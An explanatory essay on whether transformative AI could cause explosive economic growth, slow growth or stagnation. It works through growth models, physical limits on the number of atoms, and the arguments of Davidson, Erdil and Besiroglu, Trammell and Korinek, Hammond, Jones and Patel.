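# Explosive growth, slow growth or stagnation after transformative AI

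## The paths a growing economy can take

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year. It has grown by a few per cent a year for several generations. Transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most or all of the work people now do, including research, might change that rate. Some researchers think growth could exceed 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. Others expect the tasks that people still do to limit growth for decades. Over thousands of years, physical limits may rule out even the present rate.

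The arguments cover two time scales. Economic models make projections for the coming decades, seldom past 2100, while arguments from physics, such as those based on the number of atoms in the galaxy, concern millennia. A claim can be true on only one of these scales. For example, growth could speed up for fifty years and still have to stop within ten thousand.

### Growth rates and doubling times

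Growth compounds. An economy growing 2% a year adds each year's gain to the base for the next, so it doubles in 35 years and not in 50. The exact doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), with g the yearly rate written as a fraction. For low rates it is enough to divide 70 by the percentage. Modest differences in the rate become enormous over a century:

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 100 years (today = 1) |
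|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | about 350 years | 1.2 |
| 0.5% | about 140 years | 1.6 |
| 2% | 35 years | 7 |
| 3% | 23 years | 19 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 250 billion |
| 100% | 1 year | about 10^30 |

Davidson's (2021) report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, put growth in gross world product (GWP) at about 3% a year. Output per person in the technologically leading countries has grown at about 2% a year since 1900. The rest of world growth comes from population growth and from poorer countries catching up.

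### Two meanings of "explosion"

Davidson calls growth in gross world product (GWP) above 30% a year "explosive". An economy could cross that threshold and then keep growing at 35% a year for decades. Other economists use "explosion" for super-exponential growth, in which the yearly percentage rate keeps rising, though it can start from an ordinary level.

A simple model in a review by two economists, Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, can produce either. Suppose machines can replace people perfectly in production. Output is then

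Y = A·K + B·L

where K is the stock of machines, L the number of workers, B the output of one worker and A the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. To put illustrative numbers on it, take A = 1, let 40% of what the machines make go into new machines, and let 10% of the stock wear out each year. The stock then grows by 30% every year. Output soon grows at nearly the same rate, because human labour shrinks to a negligible part of the total. That is very fast, but it is still ordinary exponential growth. Now let engineers keep improving the machines. At A = 2 the same saving yields 70% a year, at A = 3 it yields 110%, and the rate goes on rising for as long as A does.

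Super-exponential growth has varieties of its own. An earlier version of the review, Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI*, separates a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound over unlimited time, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. Modellers call that date a singularity. (The same list of possible effects of AI includes a fall in the growth rate, even to below zero.)

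Hardly anyone takes a singularity as a literal forecast, and the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that any researcher in the field does. His *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats a singularity as a sign that the model must stop matching reality before the predicted date. The paper is about AI capability rather than GWP, but the same mathematics applies. If one doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months and so on, then infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on also accelerates, but it never reaches infinity. Ord shows that where improvement comes in discrete rounds, a singularity requires the length of each round to shrink towards zero quickly enough. He thinks this is very unlikely for AI research, because each kind of improvement probably needs some minimum time. Building factories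 and power stations presumably does too.

Explosive growth can still take decades. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) simulate an extreme case in which growth explodes in the mathematical sense, and incomes don't become infinite until around 2060.

### Why 2% a year cannot last

Over millennia, the ordinary growth rate needs explaining too. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, set out the best-known version of this problem in *This Can't Go On*. He starts from growth of 2% a year, which is below the current world rate and so favours the view he is arguing against. At that rate the economy doubles every 35 years. After 8,200 years, or about 234 doublings, it would be about 3×10^70 times its present size.

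Karnofsky then calculates an upper limit on the number of atoms in the Milky Way. He takes a high estimate of the galaxy's mass and treats it as all hydrogen, the lightest atom, so that the count errs upwards. This gives about 5×10^69, which he rounds up to 10^70. Nobody could leave the galaxy in the time available without travelling far faster than light, so every atom in it would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Karnofsky finds this too strange to expect, and infers that growth of 2% a year must stop at some point in the next several thousand years. At 3%, the economy would reach the same size in about 5,500 years.

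He started from an older calculation by the economist Robin Hanson, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) quotes. Hanson assumed that the economy doubles every fifteen years for ten thousand years and got a growth factor of 10^200. The same article reports an estimate by the physicist Tom Murphy that energy use growing 2.3% a year would exceed the whole output of the sun in about 1,350 years and the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy in about 2,500. Energy would limit GWP only if economic output cannot keep rising with a fixed energy supply.

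The obvious reply is that GWP measures value, not matter. This reply to Hanson appeared in a 2009 post on Econlib, an economics website: if people accept vivid virtual goods as substitutes for real ones, a shortage of atoms need not stop growth. Karnofsky answered a similar complaint in August 2021, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He grants that an experience could in principle be worth more than the whole present economy, and asks how much more it would have to be. In his example, one second of life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and for every atom in the galaxy there is a person who lives a full year of such seconds. With about 3×10^7 seconds in a year (Karnofsky's text has 3×10^8, a slip), the total is about 3×10^77 times today's GWP. At 2% growth, the economy would reach that size in roughly 9,000 years, and 1,200 years later it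 would have to be another 20 billion times larger.

This argument doesn't prove that 2% growth is impossible for so long, and Karnofsky doesn't claim that it does. It assumes that there is some limit to the value people can draw from a given amount of matter. That assumption can be modest, because the height of the limit makes little difference. A limit a million times higher would postpone the end of 2% growth by only about 700 years. Someone who thinks value has no limit can reject the argument, but they still need a reason to expect a trend that is a couple of centuries old to continue for another hundred centuries.

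### Four paths and where they end

Karnofsky sees three ways the present growth rate could end. Growth could fade until the economy stops growing (stagnation). It could accelerate until it runs into the limits (explosion). Or a catastrophe could wreck civilisation so badly that growth never regains its present pace (collapse), with human extinction as the extreme case. He thinks stagnation is not the most likely of these, partly because growth has accelerated over the long run. He also allows that something else might happen.

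In *This Can Go On, Pt. 2* (2022), the writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a "simmer scenario" in which growth slows but remains significant over the coming millennia, at 0.2% to 0.5% a year for some 25,000 years. Patel agrees with Karnofsky that 2% growth must end, but denies that anything dramatic has to follow. He proposes the scenario partly to cast doubt on lock-in, a state in which a civilisation's values or institutions stay fixed for a very long time and hardly anyone can change them.

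"Stagnation" can mean two different things, on different time scales. Karnofsky uses it for an economy that has reached its maximum size, thousands of years from now or at least after enormous further growth. Davidson, who calls stagnation "highly plausible", means a slowdown this century. On his account, growth slows because population growth slows, so the number of researchers rises less quickly while new ideas get harder to find. Such an economy may be far below any physical maximum, and a new technology could restart its growth. Evidence of a slowdown by 2100 would therefore not show that the world had reached its limits. Nor is the certainty of reaching limits within ten thousand years a reason to expect a slowdown by 2100.

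Explosive growth also ends when the economy reaches its maximum size. Karnofsky calculates that an economy doubling every year could keep growing for at most about 250 years, and one doubling every month for about 20. Steady growth of 30% a year would reach the same limit in a little over 600 years. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects growth to end up near zero whatever path the economy takes, and doesn't commit to a particular path. It notes that world growth fell from almost 6% a year in 1965 to about 3.5% in 2012, so the fastest growth may already be over, but it also takes seriously Hanson's forecast of a new era in which the economy doubles about every two weeks.

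Ord sketches how a single trajectory of AI capability can contain several of these shapes. Progress starts at a human pace, accelerates as machines take over the research, settles at a faster constant rate once the rounds of improvement cannot get any shorter, and flattens as it nears a ceiling. An economy that followed the same curve would look ordinary, then explosive, then stagnant, and observers at different dates could each be right about the growth they saw. Leaving collapse aside, people who disagree about these paths mostly disagree about the route and its speed, and much less about whether exponential growth ends.

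### How ideas set the pace

Over the next few decades the physical limits are far off. Trammell and Korinek point out that people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. What matters more on this scale is how quickly research turns up better ways of producing things, and growth economists describe that with an idea production function:

dQ/dt = q·R^λ·Q^φ

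Here Q is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology, and dQ/dt is the amount research adds to it per year. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and the constant q measures how productive they are. The exponent λ is usually at most one, since researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the results. The exponent φ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier to find, and negative if the easy ideas have gone and each further step is harder. Ord, who gives the same equation with 1−β in place of φ, traces it to 1995 work by the economist Charles Jones.

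The long-run growth rate of ideas follows in a few lines. Divide both sides by Q:

growth of Q = q·R^λ·Q^(φ−1)

For this rate to stay constant, the right-hand side must stay constant too. When φ is below one, a growing Q drags it down and a growing R pushes it up. R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and Q^(φ−1) shrinks at (1−φ) times the growth rate of Q. The two balance when

growth of Q = λ·(growth of R) / (1−φ)

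The balance is stable. If the stock of ideas grows faster than this for a while, its larger size makes new ideas harder to find, added effort can't keep up, and growth slows back down.

If λ = 1, φ = −2 and research effort grows 1% a year, ideas grow about 0.33% a year. Each time technology doubles, research effort must be eight times as large to keep the growth rate the same. This fits the pattern Davidson reports for the past 80 years, in which the number of researchers grew exponentially while the growth rate of output per person stayed constant.

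The constant q does not appear in the final formula, so changing it does not affect the long-run growth rate. If AI tools made every researcher permanently ten times as productive, growth would jump and then gradually return to 0.33%. The level of technology would end up about 2.2 times higher than it would otherwise have been, which is a large gain in living standards.

If research effort stops growing altogether, researchers still find new ideas, but each doubling of technology takes eight times as long as the one before. Growth falls towards zero even though the equation sets no upper limit on technology, which is the purest form of Davidson's stagnation. Explosive growth requires research effort to grow very fast. With the same exponents, it would have to grow 90% a year for ideas to grow 30% a year, and no human population can supply that. Machines that do research might, because an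 economy can use its own output to build more of them. R would then rise with Q instead of being set outside the model.

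## The case for explosive growth

Economists call an input accumulable when more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because an economy can turn part of its output into more factories, computers and power stations. Technology is too, up to a point, because a richer economy can pay for more research. Labour used to be accumulable, since more food meant more surviving children, but this ended in the richest countries around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. The case for explosive growth rests mainly on the idea that transformative AI would make labour accumulable again, with machines taking the place of people. The argument is about growth over decades, mostly the years to 2100.

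### From fixed labour to Y = A·K

Start with an economy in which the number of workers and the level of technology stay fixed. A standard equation for its output is

Y = c·K^α·L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour, c is a constant and α is about one third. People save a fraction s of output and invest it, and a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out each year. The stock therefore grows at the rate

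growth of K = s·(Y/K) − δ

With fixed labour, output per unit of capital (Y/K) falls as capital rises, because the same workers have more machines to look after. Doubling the machines raises output by only 26%, so each unit of capital produces 37% less. If people save 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth stops once capital is worth four years of output, because all saving then goes into replacing what wears out.

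Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do. Saving then adds to L just as it adds to K. Doubling both doubles output, since someone could build a copy of every factory together with its machine staff, and Y/K no longer falls. Count the machine workers as part of K, write A for the constant ratio Y/K, and the two equations become

Y = A·K

growth of K = s·A − δ

Nothing in the second equation drags growth down any more. Its speed depends on how much capital it takes to produce a year's output. The figures below are an illustration, with 5% of capital wearing out each year:

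| Capital is worth | Growth if people save 20% | Doubling time at 20% saving | Growth if people save 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years of output | 3% | 23 years | 11% |
| 1 year of output | 15% | 5 years | 35% |
| 6 months of output | 35% | 2.3 years | 75% |
| 3 months of output | 75% | 1.2 years | 155% |

Full automation is therefore not enough for explosive growth. In the first row, it produces growth of 3% a year for as long as the equations hold. For comparison, the American capital stock is worth about three and a half years of output, according to figures used in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), two researchers linked to the research group Epoch AI. The rows with explosive growth require machines that are cheap relative to what they produce.

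Technical progress that would add a steady 2% a year with human labour now keeps raising the growth rate, as in the earlier example of improving machines. If A starts at 2 and improves by 2% a year, the capital stock's annual growth rate rises from 35% in the first year to 44% after ten years, 54% after twenty and 75% after thirty-five.

### Davidson's three arguments

Davidson wrote his 2021 report to check a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who had put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about 80%. She defined transformative AI as AI that makes GWP grow by roughly 20% to 30% a year. Davidson used a threshold of 30% and concluded that economics gives no reason to dismiss such a forecast.

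One of his arguments is historical. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, which supported more people, who produced more ideas, so growth accelerated. Falling birth rates broke that loop, and growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady since. Machines that substitute for people would restore the loop, so by default he expects growth to accelerate again.

He also takes models that economists built to explain the steady growth of the past century and changes one assumption, so that capital can substitute very effectively for labour. Most of these models then yield explosive growth. Often it is enough for the elasticity of substitution between the two to exceed one, which means that some amount of capital, perhaps a very large one, can completely replace any worker.

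The remaining argument does not depend on a model. Growth has risen a great deal in the past, and economists still dispute why, so anyone who distrusts all the theories has no good reason to rule out another rise.

The argument from modern growth models is the strongest. It does not depend on uncertain estimates of output thousands of years ago, and it identifies the condition AI would have to meet to cause explosive growth. The argument from ignorance is a reason to assign explosive growth a probability above zero, but it gives no reason to expect it this century.

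Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth this century above 10%. He multiplies a better than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a better than one-in-three chance that it then causes an explosion. Elsewhere in the report he gives about 30% by 2100. The two figures are compatible, since the lower one is a floor, but they are far enough apart that anyone quoting him should say which one they mean. (Erdil and Besiroglu cite the 30% as conditional on advanced AI. Davidson attaches no such condition.)

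Without that kind of AI, he expects the slowdown described earlier. He finds both explosion and stagnation plausible because the same theory leads to both. He puts about 75% probability on the view that a growing population ultimately explains the steady growth of recent times. If that is right, slower population growth would slow economic growth, and large numbers of machine researchers would speed it up. Another century of steady growth is harder to explain, because most models produce it only if some parameter has exactly the right value.

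### Automating production, research or both

In the September 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek examine separately what happens if machines take over production and what happens if they take over research.

Automating production is enough on its own to accelerate growth dramatically. If technology keeps improving at a steady rate, the growth rate rises every year, as in the example above. Under ordinary assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving does not fall fast enough to stop this. If someone can build machines that do all work, however expensive, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying, which leads to full automation.

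Automating research alone does much less for growth in the long run. People still produce the goods, so output grows only as fast as technology and the workforce together. Research effort now comes from machines and grows at that same rate. In the earlier example, ideas grew one third as fast as research effort, and 1% more researchers each year gave technical progress of 0.33%. With machine researchers and a population growing 1% a year, the growth rate g of technology has to satisfy

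g = (1% + g) / 3

which gives 0.5%. That is half as much again, but far from explosive, and if the population stops growing it falls to zero.

Automated research could still cause a burst of growth. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That is about as many researchers as the world has now, and the total computing power of Nvidia chips in use has doubled about every ten months for six years. The burst might also speed up the automation of production, which would make the acceleration last. Whether automated research could set off explosive growth by itself depends on how steeply its returns diminish. They seem to diminish less steeply in software and chips than in the economy as a whole.

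Their review also covers models in which automated research might not raise growth at all. In these models, a company profits from an invention only until a better one replaces it. If inventions arrive too quickly, companies can't earn back the cost of developing them, so investment in research stops rising no matter how cheap researchers are.

When machines do both jobs, the two effects reinforce each other. If output rises by 10%, the economy can fund 10% more research, which eventually raises technology by about 3%, according to an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that both reviews use. The economy can also build 10% more machines, and if doubling the machines nearly doubles output, these add roughly another 9%. The total of 12% exceeds the initial 10%, so the next round is larger. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth accelerates if 10% more of every machine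 and other physical input that the economy can build raises output by more than 6.8%. Above that threshold, the equations lead to a singularity. The calculation already includes diminishing returns to research, so evidence that ideas are getting harder to find does not refute it.

### How much hangs on constant returns

Samuel Hammond criticizes the equation Y = A·K in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). The exponent on K has to be exactly one. If it is slightly lower, diminishing returns set in and growth eventually fades, while a slightly higher exponent makes growth accelerate towards infinite output. Hammond regards the explosive forecasts as a trivial consequence of this knife-edge condition. He also doubts the figure of 3% for research's contribution to each round, which comes from the experience of human researchers. He expects it to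 fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough.

The knife edge matters much less for the coming decades than for the very long run. Suppose the exponent is 0.95 and technology does not improve at all. Each doubling of the capital stock then lowers A by about 3%. After ten doublings, the stock is about a thousand times larger and A has fallen by 29%. An economy that began by growing at 35% a year would still be growing at 23%. Growth would eventually fade, as Hammond says, but only after a transformation that people living through it would call explosive. Much of the case also holds even if his doubt about research is justified. Growth would not accelerate without any contribution from research, but it could still be very fast if machines were cheap enough.

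Hammond's point about aggregation is more fundamental. Returns that increase within a firm may disappear in the economy as a whole, because research effort spreads over ever more products. A pizzeria may become more productive as it grows, but people eventually have enough pizza and want hamburgers, and a better way of making pizza may not help with those. Davidson examined a model of this kind by the economist Pietro Peretto, in which new firms continually dilute the effort spent on each improvement. In the model, the number of firms has to grow faster than the population, although many industries are becoming more concentrated, and a ban on new firms would send output to infinity. Davidson found these consequences odd and moved only slightly towards expecting steady growth. Peretto's model may be wrong, but it shows that increasing returns need not produce acceleration, and nobody knows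 whether something similar would hold in an economy of machines.

### How fast machines could multiply

How soon the capital stock could double depends on the price of a machine that does one person's work. Erdil and Besiroglu work this out for an economy without any technical progress, using American data. They find that growth exceeds 30% a year if

price per machine worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

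At a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. Using a common central estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, they put the computing cost of one worker at about $15,000 at 2023 prices. An economy that saved a fifth of its output would then just reach the threshold and double every 2.6 years.

This margin is smaller than it looks. The $15,000 is closer to a yearly cost than a purchase price, because it spreads the price of a chip and its electricity over three years. On the same figures, chip capacity for one worker plus three years of electricity costs nearly $40,000, and the formula then requires people to save almost 40% of output. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave out wear, and say the required saving rate would double if about 30% of the machines wore out each year. They consider explosive growth unlikely at those prices if the brain performs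 10^16 operations a second instead of 10^15. But they report that the price of computing halves about every 2.5 years, a rate that would cut it to a sixteenth in ten years. AI software might also come to need less computation than a brain does.

The larger omission is the cost of robots. Erdil and Besiroglu count only the cost of computing, though they mention that an industrial spot-welding robot costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed such a robot, their formula would give growth of only about 7% a year at a 20% saving rate, before subtracting wear, and the economy would take ten years to double. This is probably too pessimistic, because many jobs don't need a robot, a robot running around the clock works as many hours as four people, and mass production would lower prices. Even so, the cost of physical work could determine whether the economy doubles in under three years or in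 about ten.

Recent evidence covers only parts of the industrial base. The computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months, far faster than the threshold requires. But chips depend on the rest of the economy for factories, power, materials and staff. Trammell and Korinek note that Americans spend less than 2% of GDP on information-processing equipment, so spending on it can multiply for some time without straining other sectors. An automated industrial base would also have to double its mines, power lines and machine tools. Trammell and Korinek's example of robots that double in number one year and triple the next illustrates accelerating growth and is not an estimate of its speed.

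China is the best precedent for rapid growth in a whole economy. It grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, doubling about every seven and a half years. Davidson mentions living things that multiply much faster, such as bacteria that double every ten minutes under ideal conditions and phytoplankton that can double in a day. These examples show that complex systems can physically replicate at such speeds, but bacteria feed on nutrients already in their surroundings, while an economy has to mine and process materials such as copper.

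### Energy, land and other scarce inputs

Some inputs grow slowly or not at all with investment. If output needs them in fixed proportions, they will eventually stop it from growing. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this and ask how soon growth would stop.

In one passage they put the sunlight that reaches the Earth at about a thousand times present energy use, and in another at about ten thousand times. Built-up land covers roughly 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for nearly seventy times as much. Even if each unit of output kept needing as much energy and land as it does now, output could grow 30% a year for about 16 years before land ran out and for at least 26 years before energy did. These limits would prevent such growth from lasting centuries, but they leave room for an explosion that lasts a decade or two.

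Erdil and Besiroglu also use past growth to make a rough starting estimate. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the first farming societies, and in that time one obstacle, the slowdown in population growth, has halted the acceleration. From this they estimate a chance of about 40% that a new obstacle appears before the next tenfold acceleration. Given the physical room for further growth, they then consider it "unlikely" (a probability between 10% and 33%) that scarce inputs block explosive growth.

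Trammell and Korinek treat natural resources as a drag on growth. Owners of natural resources receive less than 5% of income, and the share is not rising noticeably. If it stays at 5% after full automation, the steady growth rate is twenty times the rate at which technology improves:

growth of Y = (growth of technology) / 0.05

Technical progress of 1.5% a year would then be enough for growth of 30%. If progress stayed steady, the growth rate would be very high but would not keep rising.

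The weak point is the assumption that the 5% share stays constant, which requires that the economy can replace scarce resources with machines fairly easily. Trammell and Korinek report that the measured elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs is often well below one over short periods and considerably higher over long ones, because redesigning equipment takes time. An economy that doubles every two or three years would have little time to redesign its equipment. The short-run figure would therefore apply, so energy's share of costs would rise and growth would slow, unless machines could redesign equipment much faster than engineers do now.

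### Regulation and resistance

Governments could forbid large training runs, keep AI out of courts and hospitals, or deny developers the data they need. Erdil and Besiroglu take this more seriously than they would have a decade earlier, because advanced AI now depends on huge data centres that inspectors can find. But they still think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth. The restrictions would have to hold almost everywhere for decades, against enormous economic and military incentives. Better algorithms would also reduce the computing power developers need, so enforcement would require ever closer surveillance. They expect something like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They cite England's attempt, from the 1780s to the 1840s, to keep its new textile machines and skilled workers at home. Smugglers took machines, blueprints and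 people out anyway, and Parliament gave up the policy.

That example concerns a government trying to keep a profitable technology for itself. It is harder to know whether countries will adopt a technology that ruins many of their own citizens. Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report, thinks the losers will resist. Pilots and the owners of airliners don't want their skills and aircraft to become worthless, doctors and lawyers can lobby, and public employees have strong unions. Governments already struggle with the displacement from ordinary growth. He adds that most people live in countries where incomes are five to twenty, or even a hundred, times lower than in the leading economies, often because bad government keeps existing technology out. If a huge reward were enough to remove such obstacles, those countries would have caught up long ago.

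Davidson replied that resistance could delay an explosion but would not prevent it permanently, because other regions would either follow a single permissive region or be outgrown by it. The arithmetic supports him, though growth in GWP would lag. If a region with 1% of world output grew 30% a year while the rest of the world grew 3%, it would match the rest after about 20 years, and only then would GWP growth approach the threshold. By that time the region's economy would be about 175 times its original size, which is more than the headroom on land allows within its own borders. It would need energy, minerals and building sites from countries that had chosen not to take part, and those countries could refuse or charge a high price.

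### The pace of investment

Even with money and permission, it takes years to build a power station or a chip factory. Erdil and Besiroglu add such delays to their model by letting actual investment catch up only gradually with saving. They conclude that delays of a few years reduce growth only a little, but the effect depends on how fast the economy would grow without them. If an economy saves 20% of its output and its capital is worth half a year's output, it grows 40% a year without delays or wear. In their equations, growth remains extraordinary with delays but falls to 31% with an average delay of one year, 26% with two years and 20% with five.

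Proponents point to China, which has sustained growth of about 10% a year and occasionally reached 15%, so the 30% threshold is only double a rate that has already occurred. In his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond answers that China started from a low base. It could copy factories, ports and power stations that existed elsewhere, while an economy at the frontier would have to invent what it builds. He also expects that present institutions could not survive growth at even a fraction of the threshold rate, and that anyone who forecasts explosive growth is implicitly forecasting large violations of property rights and a change of regime.

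Benjamin Jones points out that at 30% annual growth, productivity would double about every two and a half years, and most of those doublings would need new equipment. The move from horses to aeroplanes, which replaced stables with airports, took generations. Growth of 30% would repeatedly require larger changes than that within a few years. Jones also questions Davidson's argument that another tenfold rise in growth is conceivable because growth has already risen from about 0.3% to 3% a year. He replies that the ratio depends heavily on the starting figure, which might have been 0.03% or zero, and that history reliably shows a rise of only about three percentage points, far less than thirty.

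Davidson imagines an economist in 1600 wrongly rejecting 3% growth by the same reasoning used to reject 30% growth today. This is a good answer to someone who calls 30% impossible, but it doesn't show that 30% is likely. Davidson acknowledges that Jones's objection makes him less inclined to rely on the earlier tenfold increase in growth as a precedent.

AI might shorten the delays, since AI engineers would not sleep and could plan thousands of projects at once. But concrete would still need time to set, and Jones notes that an AI whose theory can only be tested with a larger particle collider must wait for one to be built.

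### More machines and more value

In the growth equations, copying every factory doubles output, but GWP measures what that output is worth to buyers. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which replace the driver, but a second fleet of them would not get anyone across town sooner and might add to the traffic. The same is true of meals and mending broken bones. In such cases, even complete automation leaves a need for new inventions, because more of the same machine is worth little. Jones also stresses weak links, the tasks that hold back everything else if machines cannot do them.

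Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in the complaint about copies. Doubling the population along with the factories fairly obviously doubles GWP, but if only the machines double, the same people must find uses for twice as much output. They expect this to make explosive growth significantly harder if AI cannot speed up research. But they think people are far from running out of uses, because the rich already consume so much more than everyone else.

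In his exchange with Jones, Davidson noted that average world output per person is about $10,000 a year, while some people consume more than $1 million. Raising everyone to that level would multiply output a hundredfold without any new kind of product, and if it took 18 years, growth would be about 30% a year. Jones answered that poor countries lag behind mainly because of corruption, conflict and insecure property, and that nobody has explained how AI would fix these problems. Davidson suggested that a shortage of skills also holds poor countries back, and that AI could supply skills directly. But some of what the rich buy, such as houses on the best streets and large human staffs, would stay scarce however many machines there were.

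Hammond adds in the Foundation for American Innovation essay that people have only 24 hours a day to consume. He expects that production would outrun demand if the owners of capital spent all their income on building more capital, as it did in China's empty new cities. GWP includes investment, so it could grow explosively for some time in an economy of robots building robots while human consumption rose much more slowly. The economist Anton Korinek, another of Davidson's reviewers, makes a related distinction between the output that people consume and the output of a largely separate machine economy. Davidson finds lasting growth of 30% more plausible for the machine economy.

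Jones and Davidson end up closer to agreement than they began. Jones finds 30% annual growth more plausible if it lasts only a limited period, such as a decade, and Davidson agrees that it becomes less plausible the longer it continues. A decade of 30% growth would make the economy about fourteen times larger. Jones regards a century of it as practically the same as a singularity.

### How the objections add up

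If AI that can do most or all work arrives in time, Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century "about as likely as not", which they define as 33% to 66%. Under the same condition, they call a probability below 20% unreasonably low. They examine nine objections and rate five of them, including scarce inputs, regulation and slow automation, as unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They rate the other four as very unlikely to prevent it, meaning a 1% to 10% chance.

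Each of the nine objections poses a small risk, but if they were independent, these ratings would put the chance that none of them applies anywhere between 9% and 57%, with even odds near the top of that range. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are not independent. If large numbers of capable machines turn out to be good at solving problems in general, they will find ways around energy shortages, slow construction and difficult research alike. If they turn out to be less useful than the growth models imply, there will also be less incentive to invest in them and to override regulation, so several obstacles will hold at once. This dependence makes it more likely that none of the objections applies, which lets Erdil and Besiroglu keep their estimate near one half.

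## Slow growth for 25,000 years: the simmer scenario

The forecasts of explosive growth concern this century. Dwarkesh Patel gave the name "simmer scenario" to a much slower path the economy might take over millennia. He published "This Can Go On, Pt. 1" on the Progress Forum, a website about technological and economic progress, on 30 July 2022, and a sequel six days later. In the scenario, growth falls to between 0.2% and 0.5% a year and stays there for 25,000 years, the time he thinks people would need to reach another galaxy. After that, the economy grows only as fast as people can spread through space.

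Patel claims that this path is plausible, but not that it is more likely than explosion, stagnation or collapse. To argue that, he would need to know when powerful AI will arrive, how much energy and computing power the galaxy can supply, and how fast innovation can go.

Growth of 0.2% a year is a tenth of the present rate in rich countries, but after 25,000 years it would make the economy about 5×10^21 times its present size. Patel guesses that 2% growth brings a technology as important as the computer every 50 years, a figure he admits he chose only because it seemed plausible. At 0.2% he expects one every 500 years, or about fifty over the period, and he concludes that no civilisation changing this much would be locked in.

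### Four rates from four densities

Patel calculates how fast the economy could grow if it took 25,000 years to reach its maximum size. That size depends on how many atoms are available and how many of them it takes to support an economy as large as today's. An economy that grows steadily until it reaches the maximum has a yearly rate of

rate = ln(atoms available / atoms per economy) / 25,000

Patel gives results for four densities. The last column repeats the calculation with 10^70 atoms, Karnofsky's upper bound for the Milky Way.

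| Matter needed to support one of today's world economies | Atoms | Patel's rate | Rate with 10^70 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single atom | 1 | above 0.5% | 0.65% |
| One human body | 10^28 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| All human bodies now alive | about 10^38 | 0.17% | 0.30% |
| The whole Earth | about 10^50 | 0.06% | 0.18% |

The two columns differ because Patel's rates imply only about 10^56 atoms, far too few for a galaxy. Robin Hanson gives 10^57 atoms for the solar system alone, in a passage that Magnus Vinding quotes in *The future of growth* (2017). Correcting the figure raises every rate, which helps Patel's argument.

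The upper bound of 10^70 atoms is too high. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, put the mass of the Milky Way and its surroundings at 3×10^42 kilograms, of which about 6.5% is ordinary matter. If all the ordinary matter were hydrogen, it would contain about 10^68 atoms. Using this count lowers each rate in the last column by only about 0.02 percentage points, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the number of atoms.

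The bottom row assumes that the value people get per atom never exceeds today's average for the whole planet. Growth then comes entirely from putting the rest of the galaxy to the same use, and it still reaches 0.18%. Reaching 0.2% would also require making each atom about fifty times as productive, which is a modest increase over 25,000 years, although putting nearly every atom in the galaxy to use is a large demand. The upper end of the simmer range is much harder to reach, because growth of 0.5% for 25,000 years would require the matter in one human body to support more than a trillion of today's world economies.

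Sandberg and Manheim made a similar calculation a year and a half before Patel, but over 100,000 years. They calculate that if people turned the whole mass of the galaxy into plutonium, valued at its 2007 price, the return on everything humanity could now invest would be 0.075% a year. If people instead turned the mass into more people who each produced a million dollars a year, the return would be 0.08%, and if each person produced as much as the whole world does today, it would be 0.1%. Even 10^100 dollars per person per year would give only 0.3%.

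These rates look lower than Patel's mainly because the period is four times as long. If each human body's worth of matter produced today's GWP, the same total growth over 25,000 years would come to about 0.4% a year, close to the corrected 0.39% in the table. Sandberg and Manheim agree with Patel about the arithmetic, but they call such returns "paltry", while Patel calls them a lot of growth.

### What the ceiling rules out

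The natural logarithm of 10^70 is about 161. If one atom can support at most one of today's world economies, then the continuous growth rate multiplied by the number of years cannot exceed 161. An economy can reach this ceiling quickly or slowly:

| Growth per year | Years until the economy reaches the ceiling |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | about 81,000 |
| 0.5% | about 32,000 |
| 0.65% | about 25,000 |
| 2% | about 8,100 |
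| 30% | about 610 |
| 100% (doubling every year) | about 230 |

The ceiling therefore rules out 2% growth for 10,000 years, as Karnofsky's calculation of 8,200 years already implied. An explosion and a simmer both fit under it, and one could follow the other. Thirty years of 30% growth would make the economy about 2,600 times larger and use up only 8 of the 161 e-foldings available. The economy could then grow by about 0.61% a year for 25,000 years. Patel's scenario has no such burst, but the physical limits would allow one.

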